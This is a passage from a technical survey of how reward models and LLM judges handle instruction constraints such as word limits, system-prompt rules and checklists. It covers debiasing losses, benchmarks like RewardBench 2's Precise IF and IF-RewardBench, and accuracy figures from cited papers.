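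$$P(x \succ x^- \mid y_c) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x^-,y_c)\big)$$

$$P(x^+ \succ x \mid y_r) = \sigma\big(r(x^+,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The model trains on the original comparisons and the new ones together. With the usual negative logarithm and equal weights, the loss for one original comparison and its two additions is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathcal{L} = &-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\\ &-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x^-,y_c)\big)\\ &-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+,y_r)-r(x,y_r)\big)\end{aligned}$$

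The second and third terms each compare the scores of one text under two prompts, so the text's detail, fluency and length cannot explain the label. A reward model that ignored the prompt could only guess. Raising the score whenever a prompt mentions length would not help either, because the prompt with the instruction should get the lower score in one comparison and the higher score in the other.

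However, none of the three terms directly compares two responses under the same limit. Suppose the long answer leads by 1.0 when there is no limit. Adding "at most 80 words" lowers its score by 0.4 and raises the short answer's score by 0.3. The model now gets both new comparisons right, yet the long answer still leads by 0.3 under the limit, and best-of-N would return it. Further training may eventually reverse the order by increasing these shifts, but the loss does not require a reversal. Relabeled pairs do require it, because they compare the two responses under the limit.

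In this construction, the better response always breaks its added instruction and the worse response always meets it. A reward model could therefore fit these comparisons without checking any word count, by shrinking the score gap between good and bad responses whenever a prompt mentions length. Adding pairs in which the chosen response meets the limit and the rejected one breaks it would remove this shortcut.

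Cai and colleagues report that their reward model outperformed an ordinary reward model and earlier debiasing methods across several model families and sizes. When they applied the idea to DPO, the resulting policies followed length instructions better and had the highest win rates for quality, with shorter responses than the other methods produced. The improvement in both length and quality suggests that the added comparisons reduce the overfitting seen in the preliminary experiments. Outperforming the other methods doesn't show how often the reward model still scores an answer that breaks the limit above one that obeys it.

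### From length to other constraints

Such data is unusually easy to build for length limits. For any two responses with different word counts, developers can choose a limit that one meets and the other violates, so they can make nearly every existing pair informative without writing new responses. For a ban on the word "very", they need a pair in which only one response contains it. An ordinary English dataset would have almost no useful pairs for the rule about French.

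Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, apply the comparison of prompts to 26 kinds of constraint, covering content, situation, style, format and examples. They take two prompts that differ in some constraints, x₁ and x₂, with a matching response to each, y₁ and y₂. The policy learns to prefer the two matched combinations to the two mismatched ones:

$$P = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y_1)+r(x_2,y_2)-r(x_1,y_2)-r(x_2,y_1)\big)$$

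If the second answer about bread has a bonus of 1.0 for detail under both prompts, the bonus is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels, leaving only how well each response fits its prompt. But when a user sends only one of the prompts, the bonus doesn't cancel and can still decide which response scores higher, as it can with Cai and colleagues' loss.

Zhang and colleagues report improvements over ordinary DPO of 2.18% on instructions built like the training data and 2.83% on other benchmarks, including IFEval. The method thus works for mixtures of constraints, but the gains are much smaller than the best ones on word limits. The two sets of figures are hard to compare, though, because the length experiment tested a single rule with fixed wording.

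*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) compares responses under a single prompt. It reverses every constraint that a sampled response failed, so that the response satisfies every constraint in the rewritten prompt. It then uses that response as the preferred one in a pair with a response that differs on at least one constraint. For the 130-word answer, "at most 80 words" would become "more than 80 words". The loss requires a wider margin when the responses differ on more constraints. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) also builds preference pairs from original and altered instructions, and reports consistent gains on four instruction-following benchmarks.

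These methods train policies on many constraints directly, so their results cannot show whether learning about length alone helps with the others. Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence because they removed only length bias and then ran IFEval, which also tests other constraints. The share of prompts on which the DPO policy met every instruction rose from 17.4% to 19.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18.0% to 19.6% with Gemma2-9B. IFEval has 541 prompts, so each gain is about nine prompts, small enough to be chance. Even a real gain could come entirely from IFEval's word limits, which shorter answers would meet more often.

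Debiasing for other features has the same limitation as debiasing for length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures the influence of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type as well as length. Removing a reward model's general bias toward bold type would stop it from rewarding bold type the user didn't request, but would not make it penalize a response that omits requested bold type.

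*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* tested its trained policies on length limits and general quality, but not on other constraints. It seems plausible that training on length limits would help somewhat with producing a required number of bullet points, because both involve comparing a count with a number in the prompt. There is less reason to expect it to help with avoiding a forbidden word, which requires matching text, or keeping a formal tone, which requires judging style.

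## Controlled comparisons with constraints a program can check

Most of the experiments on length limits tested trained policies. Researchers can test a reward model directly, and on other kinds of constraint, by having it score responses they have already checked for compliance and seeing which one scores highest.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMBar, an early test of this kind. Each of its 419 pairs has one response that follows the instruction and one that departs from it, often because a model wrote it for a slightly different instruction. LLMBar therefore mainly tests whether a scorer notices that a response does the wrong task, which is a bigger failure than exceeding a word limit.

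Preference Proxy Evaluations, introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), comes closer. One part uses 512 prompts from IFEval with 32 responses to each, and IFEval's programs decide which responses pass. Researchers can test whether a reward model scores a passing response above a failing one, or whether the response it scores highest of the 32 follows the instructions. Papers often don't report this part separately. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) averages it with mathematics, coding and two sets of knowledge questions.

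### Accuracy falls as violations become fewer

*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varies how many constraints the worse response breaks. Its test is called IFBench, but so is a benchmark for policies, so "Peng et al.'s pair test" is a clearer label.

The test set began as 500 short requests from OpenAssistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote constraints on content, style, length, keywords and format, and worked three to five of them into the wording of each request. It then removed instructions that contradicted themselves, which left 444, and wrote eight responses to each. Each pair of responses contains one that meets all the constraints and one that breaks at least one, so a scorer that guessed would be right half the time.

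| Scorer | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 78.7% | 69.2% | 59.8% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 78.7% | 69.2% | 53.8% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 74.5% | 68.4% | 58.7% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 74.5% | 61.7% | 55.7% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% |
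| GPT-4o, as a judge | 85.1% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini, as a judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, as a judge | 72.3% | 74.4% | 64.0% |

All six reward models became less accurate as the number of violations fell, with average accuracy dropping from 78% to 67% to 57%. With 264 pairs, the 95% margin of error in the last column is about 6 points either way, so the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM may have done no better than chance. The single-violation pairs are also the most relevant to the bread assistant, whose long answer breaks only the word limit.

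This pattern roughly fits the additive penalty described earlier. If each violation lowers the score by the same amount, and the other differences between the two responses' scores follow a logistic distribution, then an accuracy of 57% with one violation should rise to 64% with two and 71% with three. The actual figures were somewhat higher, perhaps because some responses in the first column break four or five constraints, or because a response that ignores most of its instructions is usually worse in other ways. In either case, the first violation seems to lower a response's score only a little.

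The labels are less reliable than a program's would be. Code cannot judge style or content, and Peng and colleagues say only that "automated verification" identified the compliant response, in a process that used GPT-4o throughout. Labelling errors would pull every score towards 50%, but probably not by much. If one label in ten were wrong, a measured accuracy of 57% would mean a true accuracy of about 59%.

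GPT-4o agreed with the label on only 54% of the single-violation pairs when asked to evaluate the responses as a whole, even though it had supplied the constraints and the responses, and apparently the labels as well. Qin and colleagues' human experts were likewise less consistent in their overall ratings than in their answers about separate requirements. RewardAgent, which Peng and colleagues built to add code checks to a reward model's score, reached 78% on the single-violation pairs.

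### Precise instructions in RewardBench 2

REWARDBENCH 2 uses code for its labels. Its Precise Instruction Following (Precise IF) set has 160 prompts. Malik and colleagues took previously unpublished requests from real chatbot users and added one constraint to each, such as "Answer without the letter u". They checked by hand that each constraint suited its request, because some constraints, such as a rule about variable names, only make sense for programming questions.

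For each prompt, one of five strong models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote all four responses. A program confirmed that only one obeyed the added constraint. The scorer succeeds only if it ranks that response first, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Using one model per prompt keeps quality roughly level and also avoids a bias. Malik and colleagues found in a separate experiment that reward models slightly favored text from the language model they had been built on.

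In the paper's main table, the 17 dedicated reward models scored between 35.0% and 45.0% on Precise IF. According to the paper's introduction, leading models score below 40%, but nine of these 17 scored above that. The eight language-model judges ranged from 33.1% for GPT-4o to 55.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges had some advantage because the team tried two prompts and reported whichever worked better. One prompt asked for the best of the four responses, and the other asked for a separate mark out of ten for each.

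All 25 scorers had their lowest of six subject scores on Precise IF. The gap is especially large between Precise IF and the Focus set, which Malik and colleagues modeled on LLMBar. The wrong responses in Focus drift off topic, and the same 17 reward models scored between 77% and 98% on it. These models are much better at detecting an off-topic answer than a forbidden letter in an otherwise good one.

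Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models and found that a larger model did not score higher. With the same preference data, a reward model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 41.9%, and one built on the 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.4%. The starting model's training may matter more than its size. Reward models built on Llama and Qwen models already trained to follow instructions scored 44.4%, while those built on the corresponding base models scored 36.2%.

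With 160 prompts, the test is too small to reliably rank reward models that score between 35% and 45%. A score near 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and that whole range spans just 16 prompts.

Labels assigned by code can also be wrong, for example when a program misclassifies a borderline case. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six items in REWARDBENCH 2's Safety set as mislabeled or debatable. Six wrong labels in Precise IF would lower a perfect scorer's result by about 4 points, which is small compared with the gap between 45% and 100%.

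### Comparing a choice of four with a choice of two

A score of 40% sounds worse than 57%, but the first is well above chance and the second only slightly. The Bradley-Terry model extends naturally to four responses, with each chosen in proportion to the exponential of its score. Let the obeying response lead three equally good violating ones by g. The probability that it comes first is then

$$P_4 = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+3}$$

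In a pair, the same lead gives a probability of e^g/(e^g + 1). Eliminating g gives the conversion:

$$P_2 = \frac{3P_4}{1+2P_4}$$

A score of 40% when choosing among four options means that e^g is 2, which corresponds to 67% on pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 55.3% corresponds to 79% on pairs.

The conversion from four-way to pairwise accuracy depends on how the scores of the three violating responses vary. If the three always received identical scores, the obeying response would beat all of them or none, so 40% accuracy in a choice of four would also be 40% on pairs. If the obeying response lost to only one rival whenever it failed to come first, accuracy on pairs would be 80%. The Bradley-Terry figure lies between these limits and is a reasonable guess when the scores vary independently.

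Four reward models took both tests, so their results provide a rough check.

| Reward model | Peng et al.'s pair test, one broken | Peng et al.'s pair test, all pairs | Precise IF, choice of four | Precise IF, converted to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 59.8% | 64.6% | 40.6% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.1% | 63.1% | 40.3% | 67% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 59.5% | 62.8% | 41.9% | 68% |
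| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 53.8% | 61.0% | 41.9% | 68% |

The converted scores are a few points above the results for all 444 pairs. Since Precise IF adds only one constraint to each prompt, the fairer comparison is with the single-violation pairs, where the same models did about 10 points worse. That may be because Precise IF appends its constraint to the request, while Peng and colleagues blended several constraints, some of them soft, into the wording. Errors in GPT-4o's labels and in the conversion could also account for part of the difference. On both tests, these reward models prefer the compliant response in more than half of the pairs, but they get roughly a third or more wrong.

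### Newer reward models

All of those scores date from the first half of 2025. The largest published improvement for a scalar reward model came in July 2025 from Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI. They trained eight reward models of up to eight billion parameters with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. They started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after people and language models checked them. Two versions built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2% and 67.8% on Precise IF, which correspond to 85% and 86% accuracy on pairs. The second was also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed.

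Their labeling process fits the earlier account of inattentive annotators. For each pair, a language model first drafted a list of qualities a good response should have and a guideline for judging it. Annotators used these and could also consult search engines and other models. In an experiment with one round of labeling, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Adding the lists and guidelines increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure with tools increased it to 3.2. These averages cover many skills, so they do not show how much of the improvement on Precise IF came from better labels.

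The other six reward models in the series were trained on the same 26 million pairs but scored only 40.0% to 49.1%. The one built on Qwen3-8B, which is about as large as the successful Llama model, scored 49.1%, 17 points lower than the Llama model. Neither data nor size alone can explain that gap. The choice of base model might, although Malik and colleagues got the same Precise IF score from Llama and Qwen models of similar size when they trained both on one dataset.

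Another possible explanation is that test material leaked into training, as it did before in the same family of models. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), Skywork removed 4,957 pairs from an earlier training set because they overlapped with prompts in the first RewardBench. For the new series, Liu and colleagues dropped any pair that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, then searched for shorter overlaps and found no real contamination. Leakage would have affected all eight models because they shared their data, although some might have memorized it better than others. Testing the models on new prompts would settle the question.

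This is still one of the strongest scalar reward models in published comparisons. *Skill-RM* (June 2026) lists its overall REWARDBENCH 2 score as 84.1%, compared with 71.0% and 70.1% for two 32-billion-parameter reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several such reasoning models and judges on Precise IF. It used 100 of the 160 prompts to develop guidance for judges and the other 60 for testing, so a score near 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points. The reasoning reward model RRM-32B scored 35.0%, no better than the scalar models of 2025. Three 7-billion-parameter reasoning models scored between 20.6% and 36.7%. Writing out an analysis evidently does not ensure that a model checks the constraint.

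Two kinds of guidance helped. One was a checklist that a model wrote for each request before the judge saw the responses. Yue and colleagues report Precise IF scores for six pairings of a checklist writer with an ordinary language model as judge, and the checklist raised the score in all six. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, scored 56.7% with checklists it wrote itself, up from 45.0% without them. *OpenRubrics* (2025), which introduced one of the checklist writers, had already reported its strongest results on instruction-following tests. But the checklists in Yue and colleagues' tests usually lowered the judges' average scores across all subjects, partly because they omitted important criteria or included rigid ones.

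The other kind, called an evaluation skill, was a fixed set of written instructions for the whole subject. A language model drafted it from the 100 development prompts and their correct answers, and the judge read it before every comparison. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 76.1%, or 91% on pairs. A simpler version brought it to 73.9%. The paper's table lists 89.89% for a smaller model with such a skill, but the average in the same row implies 58.89%.

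Changing DeepSeek-V4-Flash's instructions raised its score by about 30 points, which suggests that it could already detect many of the violations. By default, it may have given them less weight than style or detail. The skill could correct that, because it came from examples in which the compliant response always won. It may also have made the model check constraints more carefully. Either way, the judge had an advantage over the scalar reward models, because its instructions came from the test's own prompts.

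| Scorer | Precise IF | Converted to pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 leading dedicated reward models | 35.0–45.0% | 62–71% | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge | 55.3% | 79% | Malik and colleagues |
| Six Skywork-Reward-V2 models | 40.0–49.1% | 67–74% | Liu and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, two versions | 66.2%, 67.8% | 85%, 86% | Liu and colleagues |
| RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model (60 prompts) | 35.0% | 62% | Yue and colleagues |
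| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as a judge (60 prompts) | 45.0% | 71% | Yue and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with an evaluation skill (60 prompts) | 76.1% | 91% | Yue and colleagues |

The best scalar reward model has closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between 45% and a perfect score, but it still ranks a violating response first on about a third of the prompts. Newly trained reward models often do much worse. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) used four methods to train small ones from Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Their Precise IF scores ranged from 21.2% to 33.1%, and all but one were within the margin of error for guessing. One of these models scored 70.9% on Focus but only 25.0% on Precise IF.

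### The missing control

A reward model that ignores the added constraint would score 25%, the chance level, on Precise IF only if following the constraint has no effect on how good a response looks. An answer written without the letter u may read a little stiffly, and the reward model would then choose it less than a quarter of the time. If a constraint tends to improve the writing, the same reward model would score above 25%. Neither Precise IF nor Peng et al.'s pair test includes a control that scores the same responses with the constraint removed from the prompt. The change in ranking would show how much the reward model used the constraint.

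Precise IF spreads its 160 prompts over many constraints, so it has too few prompts of each type to show differences between types that an average can hide. The scores also don't measure how badly a response fails, so an 81-word answer and a 130-word answer count equally as violations of an 80-word limit.

Holding quality equal also has a drawback. In the conversion above, a score of 40% implies that the obeying response leads by ln 2, or about 0.69, measured against the ordinary scatter of scores. That lead is enough to win most comparisons between similar responses, but not against a violating response whose extra detail is worth 1.0. A policy will sometimes produce such a response during best-of-N selection or training, so a reward model that does fairly well on Precise IF might still choose the long bread answer over the short one.

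Precise IF also adds only one constraint to each user message, whereas the bread assistant must follow a user's three constraints and a developer's rule in the system prompt at once. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), which uses human labels to rank responses, includes system prompts and multi-turn conversations.

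## Ranking tests with human labels, including system-prompt instructions

Under GRPO, a policy might write eight answers about bread dough, each breaking different rules, and the reward has to rank them sensibly. A policy in training rarely produces just one perfect answer and one flawed one. *IF-RewardBench*, by Bosi Wen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, measures how well scorers rank such sets of answers. It has 842 instructions and 6,011 responses, and people labeled most of the responses one constraint at a time. The instructions include 247 with a system prompt and 202 that are conversations of several turns.

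### How the labels become an order

The instructions come from 14 earlier benchmarks, a commercial chat service and a language model that wrote 100 of them. Each contains 5.4 constraints on average. For every instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses. Three of the benchmarks, which supplied 218 of the instructions, came with checking programs, and code labeled the responses to those instructions. For the rest, two annotators independently judged whether each response met each constraint. An inspector then reviewed every disagreement and about a third of the other labels.

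Suppose three answers about bread dough have these labels:

| Response | In French | At most 80 words | Three bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |

A ranks above both B and C because it does at least as well as each of them on every constraint and better on at least one. B and C are not ranked against each other because B meets the French and bullet-point constraints, C meets only the word limit, and which matters more depends on the user. This rule, which economists call Pareto dominance, yields about 11 ordered pairs per instruction.

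Annotators then reviewed the ordered pairs and kept the 71.2% that two of them agreed were correct and clear. They removed pairs in which both responses broke the same constraint to different degrees, pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, and pairs in which the less compliant response was better written. They would have removed the long and short bread answers for that last reason. The scores therefore measure whether a scorer detects violations when little else favors the violating response, which is easier than what a reward model must do in training.

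As in Precise IF, a single model wrote all the responses to each instruction. This is closer to best-of-N and GRPO, where a single policy writes every candidate, than to a DPO dataset that pools responses from several models. Preferring longer responses would not help or hurt a reward model much, since the better response was longer in 49% of the pairs.

The 22 annotators were college students, some with master's degrees. Two of them gave the same verdict 92% of the time, but much of that agreement would arise by chance because most responses met most constraints. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.67 for the first round of labels and 0.87 between the later reviewers and the final labels. Students working from a written guideline may still read a constraint more literally than the person who wrote the request.

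### Overall rankings

Wen and colleagues compare each scorer's ranking with the labeled pairs using Kendall's correlation. If a scorer puts C pairs in the right order and D pairs in the wrong order, and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A perfect ranking gets 1, a random one gets 0 on average, and a completely reversed one gets −1. The share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so a correlation of 0.5 means the scorer ordered three out of four pairs correctly. The benchmark uses a variant, τ_b, that adjusts for ties, so the percentage conversions below are approximate.

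In the overall test, scorers received the instruction and the responses but no list of constraints. Scalar reward models scored each response. General language models compared every pair of responses, up to 28 pairs per instruction, and the researchers combined the results into Elo ratings. These judges were prompted to prioritize instruction-following, but the reward models had no such guidance, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the setup.

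| Scorer | Average | Single-turn | Multi-turn | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, as a judge | 0.513 | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini, as a judge | 0.456 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge | 0.288 | 0.397 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| GLM-4.6, as a judge | 0.270 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.189 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, as a judge | 0.054 | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.133 | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 |
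| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.124 | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 |
| RRM-32B, a reasoning reward model | 0.072 | 0.144 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.007 |

The best dedicated reward model, Skywork's, averaged 0.133, which means it put about 57% of pairs in the right order. On instructions with a system prompt it scored 0.039, or 52% of pairs. Gemini-3-Flash, used as a judge, ordered about 76% of pairs correctly overall. Another judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, ranked responses less accurately than the Skywork model despite being much larger.

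The Skywork model's high score on Precise IF carried over poorly to other kinds of instruction, so it may reflect leaked test prompts or a skill specific to simple checkable constraints. When Wen and colleagues ran both tests themselves, Skywork scored 64% on Precise IF, against 39% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model and 34% for InternLM2-20B-Reward, but its lead over the Llama model almost vanished on *IF-RewardBench*. On Peng et al.'s pair test, all three scored between 60% and 63%. On *RMGAP* (2026), a test in which prompts ask for a particular style, the Skywork version built on Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% and Skywork's Llama version 68.0%, although the Llama version had led by 17 points on Precise IF.

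Reward models did much better on one set of human labels. *RLBFF* (2025) introduced PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of responses, some with up to ten earlier turns of conversation. In one category, all three annotators agreed that one response missed a specific requirement of the prompt and the other did not. Four scalar reward models preferred the response that didn't miss the requirement in 90% to 92% of those pairs.

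The likely reason is that PrincipleBench does not match the paired responses for quality. A lapse that all three annotators noticed is probably obvious, and a response with an obvious lapse is often worse in other ways too, so a reward model could pick the right response without checking the requirement. The same reward models did less well at judging whether a response was in the prompt's language. Two models that the researchers had not trained scored 67%, though judging from the percentages, there were only about 24 such pairs.

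*Omni-Reward* (2025), a benchmark that covers images and other media as well as text, separates cases where a criterion agrees with a judge's existing preference from cases where it conflicts with it. The researchers first recorded which response the judge preferred without any stated criterion, then gave it a criterion and measured its accuracy in each group. Accuracy was 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the criterion conflicted with the preference. These are old models, but the comparison is close to the control that Precise IF lacks.

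### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Fifty of the 247 system-prompt instructions in *IF-RewardBench* come from IHEval, a benchmark in which the system prompt and the user's request often conflict. In one example, the system prompt requires a response of exactly one sentence in double quotation marks. The user asks why Algiers is the best place for a vacation and wants at least two sentences in single quotation marks. The labels reflect only whether a response follows the system prompt's rules.

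The convention behind this labeling is the instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a training dataset from OpenAI, give it an exact form. Messages rank in the order system, developer, user, tool. Start with S₀, the set of every possible response, and write Aᵢ for the responses that the i-th role would accept. Going down the ranking, each role narrows the set of allowed responses unless that would leave none:

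$$S_i = \begin{cases}S_{i-1}\cap A_i & \text{if this leaves at least one response}\\ S_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the bread assistant's system prompt requires French and a user asks for English, no response satisfies both, and the answer has to be in French. If the user also asks for at most 80 words, the formula, taken literally, discards that request too, because the user's demands as a whole conflict with the system prompt. Guo and colleagues' explanation is more sensible because it drops only the instructions that conflict, so the 80-word limit still applies.

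Most scorers ranked the responses to these 50 instructions worse than chance. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages, assuming each instruction has equal weight.

| Scorer | Single-turn | 50 instructions from IHEval | Other 197 system-prompt instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, as a judge | 0.589 | 0.161 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5-mini, as a judge | 0.521 | 0.211 | 0.46 |
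| DeepSeek-V3.2, as a judge | 0.397 | −0.474 | 0.38 |
| GLM-4.6, as a judge | 0.359 | −0.568 | 0.38 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.153 | −0.489 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.109 | −0.406 | 0.17 |
| RRM-32B | 0.144 | −0.459 | 0.12 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.061 | −0.269 | 0.08 |

Apart from these conflicts, reward models handle system-prompt instructions about as poorly as single-turn ones. The Skywork model's 0.039 is the average of a weak positive result on 197 instructions and a strong negative one on 50. A developer whose users don't contradict a rule about French should therefore expect roughly the same poor sensitivity as for any other constraint. But if a user asks for English, the reward model will usually favor the answer that breaks the rule.

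A correlation of −0.489 means that the Skywork model ranked only about a quarter of the pairs in the labeled order. A scorer that ignored constraints would have a correlation near zero, so the Skywork model may well have penalized responses that broke the user's constraints. The effect could be stronger here than elsewhere because a response that obeys the system prompt in these cases often breaks several of the user's rules at once. Other features of the responses might also contribute. In the Algiers example, the response that follows the user is much longer, and reward models tend to score longer responses higher.

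The judges' written explanations show more directly how they reached the wrong answer. GLM-4.6 identified which Algiers response obeyed the system prompt, but chose the other because the user's request was more recent and more specific. Gemini-3-Flash chose the response that followed the system prompt in that case, but chose the one that followed the user in another, where the two called for different bullet marks, section breaks and capitalization in a blog post. The prompt for these comparisons instructed judges to choose the response that better followed the user's instructions, and didn't state that system prompts take priority. Adding a sentence with that rule may therefore prevent some of the failures. A scalar reward model can't be given the rule this way and would have to learn it from its training pairs.

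Policies make the same mistake. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) placed competing instructions in different parts of a conversation and used code to check which one the model followed. On tasks that involved tools or writing files, all 26 model configurations followed a policy rule at the start of the conversation less often when it was in the system or developer message than when it was in a labeled user message. If many preference pairs come from models that behave like this, and from annotators who judge answers from the user's point of view, reward models have little opportunity to learn the hierarchy.

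*SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) suggests a different cause. Reward models usually read the system prompt, the user's message and the response as one sequence, so they treat the system prompt like any other context. Kim, Kang and Kim instead keep the system prompt separate and add a small network that compares it with the response so far and scores each candidate for the next token. They trained the network with a Bradley-Terry loss on about 65,000 examples in which the chosen response followed the system prompt better.

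With Llama-3.2-3B writing the responses, the new method raised a GPT-4o-mini judge's average score from 3.81 to 4.23 out of 5. Best-of-N selection with a conventional reward model trained on the same data reached 3.92. The new method also steers the choice of each token and adds a signal from the language model, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of reading the system prompt separately. Scores were nearly equal on single-turn instructions and on the 197 other system-prompt instructions, which suggests that blending the texts is not the main problem.

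Another approach is to score the two demands separately. *HIPO* (2026) uses one judge prompt to score compliance with the system prompt and another to score usefulness to the user, and trains the policy on both scores. The developer can then decide how much compliance to require before usefulness counts.

### Judging one constraint at a time

*IF-RewardBench* has a separate test in which the judge also receives a checklist of the instruction's constraints and decides whether a response meets each one. The response's score is the share of constraints the judge marks as met. Scalar reward models cannot be tested this way. The correlation between these scores and the labeled order was 0.609 for Gemini-3-Pro, the best of 14 judges, and 0.755 for people who had not worked on the original labels. There is no human result for the overall rankings, so 0.755 is not an upper limit for the reward models'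 correlation of 0.133 on those rankings.

The checklist identifies the constraints for the judge. Annotators corrected it by hand, and in the conflict examples it lists only the system prompt's requirements, so the judge doesn't have to decide whose instruction takes priority. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.415 on system-prompt instructions with a checklist and 0.208 without one, but that difference includes the benefit of not having to find the constraints or resolve conflicts itself.

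Even with the checklist, judges were much better at recognizing compliance than at catching violations. Wen and colleagues report an F1 score for each. For violations, it combines precision P, the share of flagged violations that are real, with recall R, the share of real violations that the judge flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

According to the human and program labels, responses met 74.6% of the constraints. A judge that always answered "followed" would have a precision of 0.746 and a recall of 1 on followed constraints, for an F1 of about 0.85. Its F1 on violations would be zero. A judge that always answered "violated" would have an F1 of about 0.41 on violations and zero on followed constraints. The benchmark averages F1 over examples, so these baselines are approximate.

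| Judge | F1, followed constraints | F1, violations |
|---|---|---|
| Always "followed" | about 0.85 | 0 |
| Always "violated" | 0 | about 0.41 |
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.853 | 0.336 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.845 | 0.335 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.840 | 0.251 |

Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct had an F1 of 0.84 on followed constraints, slightly below what a judge would get by marking every constraint as followed. Half of the 14 judges scored at or below both constant-answer baselines. They were not guessing, since no constant answer reaches both baselines at once, but they evidently missed many violations. These errors matter most for training, because if a judge passes a 130-word answer under an 80-word limit, the policy gets the same reward for that constraint as it would for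 complying.

People's F1 on violations is also only 0.744. Some of their errors come from constraints on which reasonable readers disagree, so even a perfect judge might not match the labels much more often than a careful person does.

Judges did best on numerical and format constraints, such as word counts and JSON. They did worst on style and situation constraints (requests to play a role or write for a particular setting), where the gap between judges and people was also largest. Judges did worse when an instruction set a sequence of tasks with separate requirements, or a conditional rule, than when several requirements all applied at once. For example, a conditional rule might ask for a description of a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese otherwise.

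Rankings were less accurate with more constraints and in conversations of four or more turns. They were also less accurate when stronger models had written the responses, probably because those responses contained fewer violations and differed less from one another. Similarly, accuracy dropped on Peng et al.'s pair test when the worse response broke only one constraint. A judge that works well early in training could therefore become less useful as the policy improves.

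Models judged better when they reasoned at length before giving a verdict, and taking a majority vote over several attempts helped somewhat further. Voting removes random errors but can't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time. On the checklist test, GLM-4.6's correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.284 without reasoning. With reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, it rose to 0.484, and nine attempts brought no further gain. Qwen-3-32B gained little from voting on the same test, going from 0.285 to at most 0.298. On the overall test, five votes raised its correlation from 0.129 to 0.165, still far behind the stronger judges.

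### Business rules in long conversations

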